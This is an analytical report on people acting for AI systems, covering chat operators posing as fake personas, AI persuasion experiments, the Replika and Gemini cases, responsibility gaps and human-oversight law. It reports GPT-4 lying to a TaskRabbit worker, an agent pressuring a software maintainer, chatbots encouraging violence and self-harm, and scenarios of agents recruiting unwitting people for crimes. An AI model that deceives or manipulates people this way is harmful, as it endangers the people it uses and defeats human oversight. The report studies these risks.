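People may also value a comforting message less when they learn that an AI helped write it. In January 2023, Rob Morris, co-founder of the peer-support service Koko, described a trial in which volunteers could use GPT-3 to help write their replies. About 4,000 people received these messages and rated them more highly than messages written by people alone. But Morris said that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, and Koko ended the trial. Rubin and colleagues similarly found that people rated a supposedly human reply as less empathic if they suspected that an AI had helped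 with it. Zhao found no clear effect of this kind, though her sample may have been too small to detect one.

A company can therefore gain by having an AI write messages that appear to come from a person. The customer gets the AI's wording and is reassured by the human label, but only because they falsely believe a person wrote the message. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants in Rubin and colleagues' research were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. Someone who waits two weeks for a person's attention and receives a chatbot's answer has lost something, even if the answer is well written.

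### People paid to write affection

Some workers are paid to be warm to customers under false names. Asia (2025), in *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, describes his work as a chat operator in Nairobi. He wrote it for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers investigate their own industry, and interviewed seven colleagues. The job was advertised as "interactive and creative communication" with customers, but he wrote romantic and sexual messages as characters the company had invented.

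He usually played three to five characters. One day he might be a 24-year-old student in California and a 30-year-old man in Florida. Several operators could share a character, so he often took over conversations that others had started. He had to read the earlier messages, work out the character's history and continue without the customer noticing the change.

The company paid him five cents for each message that was long enough, and tracked how quickly he replied and how long he kept customers engaged. If reading the history and writing a reply took one minute, he would earn $3 an hour. Managing several conversations at once could raise his pay but would leave him less time to think about each customer.

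Asia suspects that he was training, or even impersonating, AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners. Customers sometimes asked whether he was real, and the company recorded everything he wrote. His suspicion is reasonable, since thousands of affectionate conversations would be useful training data. But customers of an ordinary dating site might also ask whether they are talking to a bot, and a company that pays by the message has to count messages anyway. The company never told him what it did with the conversations.

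404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* goes further and describes Asia as the human labour behind AI sex bots. This later report is about the same worker, so it doesn't independently confirm the connection. His testimony is strong evidence of what the job involved, but much weaker evidence that AI companions depend on people like him.

Similar work exists without AI companions. In 2024, the journalist Brendan Koerner described in *Wired* working as a "chatter", someone who writes to OnlyFans subscribers while posing as the performer they are paying to talk to.

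If Asia's suspicion is right, his work combined both ways in which feelings enter an AI system, because each message comforted a customer and then was used to train a model to comfort others. Unlike the people who chose between answers for InstructGPT, Asia did not know whether he was training a model, so he could not ask for more money or refuse.

His account also shows that human authorship doesn't guarantee what people seem to want from a human label. A real person wrote the messages his customers received, but the student in California didn't exist and the affection was part of the job. A customer who would be disappointed to learn that a program had written "I love you" would probably be just as disappointed that a person had written it for five cents.

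### What the work costs

Asia says he hid the job from his wife, partly because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. He wrote declarations of love to strangers while his family slept three metres away, and then struggled to say the same words to his wife. He slept badly, withdrew from people close to him and felt guilty at church, where he helped run services. As a straight man, he felt revulsion when he had to answer other men's sexual messages as a willing woman. He writes that the platform "stripped me of my right to say no", since he could not skip a conversation.

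The company sometimes tested whether its operators were human. During one test, Asia found himself arguing that he was a real woman and giving details of her periods and dating life, although he only had to show that he wasn't a bot.

His colleagues describe related harms. One said the job had damaged her religious work. Another had come to think of love as fake, and his partner left with their two-year-old son. We can't tell from these accounts how common such harm is, because Asia interviewed only seven colleagues, and people the job had hurt may have been more willing to talk. Poverty, overdue rent and a second job would also have put pressure on his marriage.

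Broader research makes the link between pretending and distress more plausible. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in 1983 for managing one's feelings as part of a paid job, as flight attendants do when they stay cheerful with rude passengers. In 2011, Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe combined 95 studies of such work. Workers who more often faked feelings, which psychologists call surface acting, tended to be more exhausted and less satisfied with their jobs. The link was much weaker or absent for workers who tried to feel the emotions they displayed.

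Most of these studies measured a correlation, so exhaustion may also lead people to fake more. They covered more ordinary jobs, in which workers can usually talk about a difficult customer at home. Asia had to perform love and desire for hours under several identities, and couldn't tell his family why he was upset. This was probably at least as harmful as having to smile at passengers.

Other workers in the AI industry also report severe distress. Just Tech's *AI Labor in Asia* quotes a moderator in Hyderabad who compared each day's work to entering a "torture chamber", and describes nightmares and suicide attempts among workers in Manila. They did other kinds of data work, where disturbing material may cause much of the harm, so their accounts are poor evidence about the effects of feigning affection. The accounts do show that outsourcing companies often leave workers to cope with psychological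 harm alone.

Some of what hurt Asia came from the company's rules rather than from the messages themselves. The company could let operators pass a conversation to a colleague, which should be easy when several people already share each character. It could also let operators tell their families and a counsellor what they do, without revealing anything about customers. Operators would still be faking affection, but they would have a way to refuse and someone to talk to.

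## How an AI system can influence the people who act for it

A person who acts for an AI system can stop a harmful plan only if they recognise that it is harmful and are willing and able to refuse. Asia, the chat operator in Nairobi, was badly placed to do either. When the AI system gives the instructions, it also controls much of what the person knows about the job.

An AI system can influence a proxy by paying them, hiding what the work is for, persuading them that the work is justified, or becoming something they love and want to please. It can do any of this without intentions of its own. For example, a chatbot may encourage someone only because its training rewarded agreeable replies.

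### Payment and hidden purposes

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that an AI agent can persuade people just as a chatbot can, but can also pay them. Someone who accepts $40 to collect a package doesn't have to like the requester or believe in the plan.

Payment can also make it harder for a worker to stop halfway. On marketplaces such as RentAHuman, workers usually get paid only after they finish the job. A worker who takes a taxi to a pick-up point and then becomes suspicious loses the fare and the fee by going home. A platform could reduce this pressure by paying for part of the job when a worker reports a reasonable concern, although some workers would invent concerns to get the money.

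Ordinary employers also pay people to do things they wouldn't do for free, and this is usually fine. The practice becomes more dangerous when the worker doesn't know what the job is for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* compares this to a heist film in which only the person in charge knows the whole plan. Suppose one worker photographs a shop's back door, another asks when deliveries arrive, and a third rents a van. Each job looks harmless, so even honest workers would have no reason to refuse.

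A platform that sees all three jobs could notice the pattern, but the requester can spread them over several accounts or websites. This danger is still mostly theoretical, because the paper describes scenarios rather than actual crimes.

Asking about the purpose doesn't always help either. The TaskRabbit worker who helped GPT-4 with a CAPTCHA asked a sensible question and got a false answer.

### How persuasive AI systems are

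*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

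The human persuaders were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The "selected" members of the public had done well in an earlier persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points, compared with the control group | AI's lead, in points |
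|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coached debaters, the lead compares them with the AI models in the same experiment. Their coaching lasted about eight hours, and they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

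The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were very poor at noticing them. The share of false claims correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

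A worker who asks an AI agent whether a job is legitimate could receive a long, convincing answer and miss the false parts. A platform could give workers a way to check the facts without relying on the agent, such as a verified telephone number for the deployer. This would help more than limiting how much the agent writes and how quickly, because a slower agent might still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

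### From a changed opinion to an action

A proxy has to do something, not just agree with a policy, so the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is more relevant here because it measured an action. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

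This is good evidence that an AI model can get people to do something easy and respectable. It doesn't show how many people would deliver a suspicious package or break a safety rule. The money came from the researchers, and giving it away took no effort and carried no risk of arrest. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

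The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Fading of the effect would hardly matter for an errand that takes an afternoon, but it could matter more for a plan that takes months. An agent that manages someone can talk to them every day, but these experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

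### The chatbot companion in *R v Chail*

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill.

Earlier that month, Chail had created a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika. BBC News' *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that they exchanged more than 5,000 messages. He had joined the app on 2 December, so they averaged over 200 a day.

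Some replies from the chatbot, Sarai, encouraged Chail. According to Vice, the prosecutor read out an exchange in which Chail said he was an assassin and Sarai replied, "I'm impressed". *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes another in which Chail asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

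Other replies did the opposite. Sarai told him that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve, it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. A chatbot that mostly goes along with the mood of a conversation could produce all of these replies without a plan.

Chail's plan was his own, so he was not acting as the chatbot's proxy. The judge, Hilliard, found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. Chail bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika.

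The chatbot may still have made things worse. One psychiatrist told the court that Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts would have made him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard accepted that Chail had come to believe he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot, but did not find that the chatbot had caused the plan. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* goes too far in claiming that Hilliard found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime.

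The chatbot also seems to have helped stop the attack. Chail told police that he gave himself up after remembering that Sarai had said his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. The judge sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five on licence. He was to stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough for prison.

Chail remained attached to Sarai even though he knew it was a machine. A week before his arrest, he asked whether it loved him only because it was programmed to, and it replied that it was an AI. The next day it told him their love was real. Chail still believed they would be together after his death.

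### The Gavalas lawsuit

The family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot gave him missions to carry out. Gavalas died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*.

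Fortune (2026) summarises the family's account. Gavalas talked to a voice version of Google's chatbot Gemini as his "AI wife". He came to believe it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport, and in late September he travelled to the area in tactical gear. *Father Claims Gemini Encouraged Son's Delusion, Suicide* (Mealey's, 2026) reports the allegation that Gemini sent him on a mission designed to cause mass casualties. The family says that after the mission failed, the chatbot encouraged him to end his life so that he could be with it.

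The family blames Google's design choices as well as the individual messages. According to the complaint, as quoted by CBS News, the company designed Gemini to "never break character" and to keep people engaged through emotional dependency.

Google denies designing Gemini to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, the company says Gemini told Gavalas that it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times", but admits that AI models are not perfect.

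Parts of both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and return to a dangerous story in the next. The complete conversations would show how often Gemini did each and how Gavalas responded, which matters much more than the number of warnings.

Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that the family cannot base such a claim on words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model, and that the constitutional right to free speech protects the use of such tools (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026). The family replies that Gemini's outputs are not speech (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026).

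This dispute is about whether the law allows the claim. At this stage, a US court generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so a ruling for the family would not confirm them. The missions were still allegations when Google filed its reply in July 2026.

If the family is right, Gavalas acted physically on a task that came from the chatbot's story and that no deployer had asked for. But neither case shows how most people would react. Chail was seriously ill, and the lawsuit calls Gavalas a "vulnerable user", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Someone who exchanges a few messages about a parcel has much less time to become attached.

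### How often people refuse

Experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 suggest that people are also more likely than machines to refuse dishonest instructions. In one task, people earned more money by reporting higher die rolls, and they could instruct another person or an AI model to make the report. Across the tasks, human agents complied with instructions to cheat as much as possible roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the time, while the AI models complied roughly 60 to 95 per cent. Newer models may refuse more often.

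In these experiments, people gave the instructions, and the human agents could see that the instructions were dishonest. The results therefore support putting a person in the chain only if that person can see what they are taking part in. A worker who receives one harmless-looking step from an AI agent can't see this.

The same research shows that delegating can also make the person who delegates less honest. About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were when they could give a machine a general goal, such as making more profit. Choosing a goal may feel less like cheating than typing a false number. A deployer who gives an agent a goal may also never see the instructions it sends to a worker.

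Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s suggest that distance also affects the person who follows the orders. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed was the strongest electric shock when an experimenter in the room told them to. When the experimenter gave the orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. This is encouraging, because an AI agent also gives orders from a distance. But when participants only helped with the procedure and somebody else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued to the end. People may refuse much less often when their part seems minor, as it would if an agent split a plan into errands.

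Some people have also resisted AI agents outside the laboratory. Carson ignored some of Luna's requests, and Rogers did not answer an agent's messages about the flowers. In August 2026, an open-source software maintainer refused to give in to pressure from an AI agent during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

### When a person acts as a brake

One person's refusal may not stop a plan if the AI agent can simply ask somebody else. Suppose 30 per cent of workers would accept an openly dishonest job, which is within the range for the human agents in the *Nature* study. If workers decide independently, the chance that all k of them refuse is

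0.7ᵏ

If each worker independently has a 70 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is about 17 per cent with five workers and about 3 per cent with ten. An agent that can ask ten workers would therefore almost certainly find one who accepts, even though most workers are honest. If the platform closed the listing after the first worker refused and reported it, the job would go ahead only 30 per cent of the time. The platform would need to check such reports, because some would be mistaken or malicious.

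A person is an effective check on an AI system when they understand its plan, can refuse without losing too much, and are hard to replace. The Stockholm baristas came close to meeting these conditions with the eggs, since they understood Mona's plan and Mona could not cook without them. An employee who must approve a bank's large payments can be an even stronger check, as long as the software can't send the request to a more willing colleague.

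A worker who gets one small part of a plan through a marketplace is usually a mere conduit. Even if they are honest and careful, they don't have the information that would make them refuse. A deployer or platform that wants workers to act as a safeguard has to give them this information and pay them for the time they spend checking it.

Someone who is attached to a chatbot may fully understand its plan and still be unable to judge the plan well, so more information about it may not help them much. They are more likely to stop following it if they also talk to a friend, relative or doctor outside the conversation. A chatbot that discourages this removes one of the best chances of stopping them.

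## Who is responsible when a person acts on an AI system's instructions

If an errand causes harm and the worker could not have known its purpose, blaming the worker seems unfair. But no court can imprison the AI agent that gave the instructions, and the agent's deployer may say nobody could have predicted its instructions. This could leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

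### The argument for a responsibility gap

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from a condition that most people accept. We can fairly hold someone responsible only if they had enough control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. A machine's manual normally passes control from the manufacturer to the user by telling the user what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

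Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement, for five reasons:

1. Programmers do not write the rules that such a machine ends up following, and often cannot read those rules to look for errors.
2. The machine's surroundings go on shaping its behaviour after it leaves the factory.
3. To keep adapting, the machine has to learn while in use, and it learns partly by making mistakes.
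4. People often cannot supervise it, because it is too fast, has better information than they do, or works where no expert is available.
5. Society cannot do without such machines.

He concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be responsible for them. One of his examples is a lift that learns how people move around an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed.

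The third premise fits today's AI agents less well than it fits the lift, because a language model usually doesn't change between conversations. But the model is still hard to predict, since nobody can simply read its rules and it responds to whatever text it receives. The fifth premise is the weakest. A rural clinic without a pathologist may need a machine that detects cancer, but a café can order eggs without an AI agent.

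A deployer that could have managed without an unpredictable system can be held responsible for choosing to use one. Suppose an employer's software reviews 10,000 workers a year and wrongly recommends dismissal for one in 1,000. The employer can't predict which workers will be affected, but it knows there will be about ten. The same applies to a developer that releases a model after its own tests have shown what tends to go wrong.

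Matthias rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing how often a machine fails does not guarantee that it will work on a given day. That standard is too strict, because we blame a driver who speeds past a school for taking a risk, even though the driver doesn't know which child might run into the road. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning.

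The reply works less well when a deployer has tested an agent carefully and the agent then causes a kind of harm nobody had seen before. Blaming the deployer would be harsh, but the law can still make the deployer pay, much as employers often pay for their employees' mistakes. Society can also share the cost through insurance or taxes, as Matthias points out. The victim then gets compensation even if nobody deserves punishment, so the remaining gap is mainly one of blame.

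### When blame falls on the nearest person

When several people are responsible for a harm, the wrong one can still be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

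Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. For weeks, managers had also put up with a recurring blockage in the pipes.

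Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. Most of the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and partly because the technicians couldn't have known that anything was wrong. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news at once and a camera shows them making a mistake.

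### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

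The car was travelling at 45 mph and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, enough time to cover about 113 metres at that speed. The software tracked her throughout but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a crash was coming, its design ruled out emergency braking and relied on Vasquez to act. Vasquez was looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

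The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her personal phone. The contributing factors it identified were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, the company had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

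Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the two sides still disagreed about what she had been looking at. The authorities said she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

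Vasquez had more control than the Therac-25 technicians. She had a brake and a steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. She was therefore partly responsible, so the case is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone.

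But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber could have expected this, yet it chose to rely on one person's attention and removed a second operator and a second braking system that might have made up for a lapse. The company paid a settlement and stopped its tests in Arizona, but only the operator, who had made none of these decisions about the car's design or staffing, was held criminally responsible.

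The NTSB's wording may have made this look fairer than it was. The board looks for ways to prevent future accidents and states that it does not assign fault, but a reader could easily take "probable cause" to mean "the person most to blame". Most of the board's new recommendations were for regulators, and one was for Uber to finish setting up a proper safety management system.

### When an agent hires someone to commit a crime

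Unlike Vasquez, someone whom an AI agent hires for an errand may not know what the job is for, and criminal liability usually depends heavily on what a person knew. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal researcher Joshua Krook examines who would be liable, mainly under English law, if an agent hired people to carry out parts of a crime.

In one scenario, a user gives an agent a legal instruction, to make lots of money. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people to register a company and organise meetings. The user returns weeks later and is shocked to find this. In another, the user hides behind a shell company or uses a model that requires no account, so the police can't tell whether the agent followed its instructions or went beyond them. In a third, several agents divide up the work and hire people separately, so each worker sees only a small part of it.

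| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds lawful instructions | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| The user is anonymous | Not liable in practice | Unlikely to be liable | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents split the work | Depends on intent | Very unlikely to be liable | Depends on knowledge |

Krook also covers a group of users and a user who plans a crime, and counts 20 outcomes, one for each party in each of the five scenarios. He finds no liability in nine of them. This count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine outcomes concern the AI agent, which current law cannot convict. There is also no gap if at least one person is guilty of the crime. The scenario with lawful instructions is the most convincing example of a gap, because there may be no human who meant any harm.

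The doctrine of the innocent agent explains the last column of the table. When someone commits a crime through a person who doesn't know what they are doing, the law treats the first as the perpetrator and the second almost as an instrument. If a man kills someone by sending a poisoned cake with a courier who doesn't know about the poison, the man is the murderer and the courier is innocent. The term is confusing here because the "agent" is the human worker, not the AI.

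The man can still be guilty if he tells an AI agent to have the poisoned cake delivered, because he intends the death and brings it about. But the doctrine requires a guilty person at the start of the chain. If the AI agent came up with the poisoning while pursuing a lawful goal, the courier is still innocent, and there may be nobody else to convict.

Whether a worker is criminally liable can depend on what they knew. Suppose an AI agent pays someone to rent a van for a bank robbery. The worker has committed no crime if they think the van is for moving furniture, but can be guilty of assisting the robbery if the agent has told them about it, even though the agent itself can't be convicted. English courts require a helper to know at least the essential facts that make the act a crime.

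The difficult case is a worker who suspects something and decides not to ask. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so avoiding the question is not a safe defence. But an odd request alone is not enough to show that the worker knew about a crime, since many harmless errands on RentAHuman are also odd.

### Krook's proposals

To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risks of AI agents are common knowledge. A court could then hold a user liable without proof that they intended harm or were careless. He borrows the idea partly from the law on dangerous animals, whose keepers may have to pay for the damage they cause. He recognises that an agent may never have behaved dangerously before, in which case its user has no reason to supervise it closely. It could be reasonable to make such a user pay compensation, but not to give them a criminal record.

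He also suggests a new offence of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its developer's safety restrictions. This would make it easier to prosecute someone who removed the restrictions before a crime. But researchers jailbreak models to find weaknesses before criminals do, and the threat of prosecution could discourage them. The offence would need to cover only jailbreaking for a harmful purpose, or at least exempt honest testing.

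Krook proposes that developers be strictly liable when their systems threaten society as a whole, as companies are when their chemicals escape into a river. He would also let courts infer a company's state of mind from its procedures, so a company with no serious testing could count as reckless even if no single employee was. A developer could object that nobody yet knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak, so strict liability would punish even the most careful company. Judging a company by its procedures avoids this problem, but a company could respond by producing impressive safety documents that nobody follows.

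His proposals for workers are the most worrying. He expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care for people who take instructions from AI agents, and he would extend strict liability to workers for commonly known risks. A duty of care makes sense when an agent asks someone to pass a large sum through their own bank account. But a worker who earns $25 for an errand can't investigate the requester, and strict liability could punish them for being deceived.

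Krook notes that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can find, which gives the police a reason to look for a way to hold the worker responsible. A moral crumple zone could arise on a hiring platform in this way. It would be better to require platforms to verify a human deployer for every agent and to hold a deposit from that person. The police would then have someone else to question, and an injured party would have someone to sue.

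Krook rejects the idea of convicting the AI agent. If a court banned one copy, its user could open a new account and start another. Fining an agent that controls money is more feasible, but the money would normally come from its user, so the court might as well fine the user directly.

### Meaningful human control

Matthias assumes that a person who can't predict or correct a machine's actions doesn't control them. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a less demanding idea of control. They called it meaningful human control, a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. Their account has two conditions, and neither requires anyone to be operating the machine when it acts.

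The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A delivery robot that stops for a child satisfies this condition in that situation, even if nobody is watching. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

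Uber's test car failed the tracking condition because it detected Herzberg but did not respond in time, although her presence was an overwhelming reason to brake. Uber had limited sudden braking to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. Avoiding unnecessary braking was also a human reason, so applying the condition depends on a judgement about which reasons matter most.

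The tracing condition points to people at Uber as well as to the driver, Vasquez. She knew how the car worked and that she had to watch the road. Uber's managers and engineers were at least as well placed to understand the car's limits, and they had decided how much its safety would depend on her.

This condition also helps with hired workers. Harm can't properly be traced to someone who rents a van without knowing it is for a robbery, because they don't understand the plan. A deployer who knows that an agent can hire strangers without approval is a much better candidate for responsibility. But the condition works only if such a person exists, and a company could avoid having one by making sure that no employee understands the whole system. Laws can prevent this by requiring the company to appoint someone who does.

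### Legal duties in December 2026

Several laws now require a person to take part in decisions that software makes or recommends. Their wording differs, and some of the most important duties do not apply yet.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's high-risk systems include those that employers use to decide on promotions or dismissals.

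These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply to listed uses such as employment from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts solely automated decisions. Its exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

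A company may not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having someone sign each decision. Guidance from European data protection authorities says that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also made it harder to avoid Article 22, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

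The EU's Platform Work Directive covers couriers and others who find work through digital labour platforms, including many who are self-employed. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. It must also let the people who oversee its software override the software's decisions, and may not punish them for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and workers will generally depend on those laws.

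California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a term the Act does not define, a person has to corroborate the decision with the data behind the output or with other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews.

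The Californian duties start on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives 1 January instead, but a third article there, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, confirms the July date. Unlike the vetoed 2025 version, the enacted version does not cover independent contractors, so it would probably do little for someone who runs errands through RentAHuman.

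### A dismissal that a manager signs

Suppose a chain of shops uses software that scores employees' attendance from their timecards. The software labels one shop assistant as chronically absent and recommends dismissal. A manager has 30 such recommendations to deal with on a Friday afternoon and spends less than a minute on this one. She signs the dismissal without opening the assistant's file, which would have shown that the assistant was on legally protected leave.

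| Law | Position in December 2026 | What the signature has to involve |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Meaningful involvement by someone who can change the result |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Applies to employment from December 2027 | Oversight by someone with competence, training, authority and support |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | A human decision to close a platform worker's account, with written reasons |
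| California's No Robo Bosses Act | Applies from July 2027 | Corroboration by a person if the employer relies primarily on the software |

If the shop is in the EU, the assistant could argue under Article 22 that the software made the decision. The manager had the authority to refuse but did not use it, and a record of 30 signatures in half an hour would support this argument. The SCHUFA judgment also helps, but it concerned a score that one company passed to another, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to a single employer. The assistant could also challenge the dismissal under ordinary employment law, because taking protected leave is not misconduct.

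From December 2027, the AI Act would also require the employer to act before anything went wrong, by choosing a competent overseer, training her and supporting her. Giving her one afternoon to review 30 dismissals would hardly count as support. If checking a file properly takes 20 minutes, 30 files take ten hours, so the employer has in effect decided that nobody will check most of them properly. The Platform Work Directive would not protect the shop assistant, who works in an ordinary shop, but it might protect a courier who lost an account in the same way.

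In California after July 2027, the employer would probably argue that it did not rely solely on the software, because a manager signed. A court might disagree, since a signature without any review adds nothing to the software's output. Even if the court accepted the employer's argument, the employer would still have relied primarily on the software, and the manager corroborated nothing. If she had opened the file, she would have found the leave, and the employer could not have used the output.

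The employer would also have to give the assistant a separate written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on the software and that a person corroborated the result, and telling the assistant whom to contact. Here the statement about corroboration would be false. The assistant could ask for a description of the personal data the software had used, which might reveal the mistake. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), the state's labour commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the Act.

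If the duties had applied in August 2026, Luna's recommendation to dismiss the late worker in San Francisco would probably also have counted as the output of an automated system under the Act. Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and knew about the lateness, so it would have had much better evidence of corroboration than this employer has.

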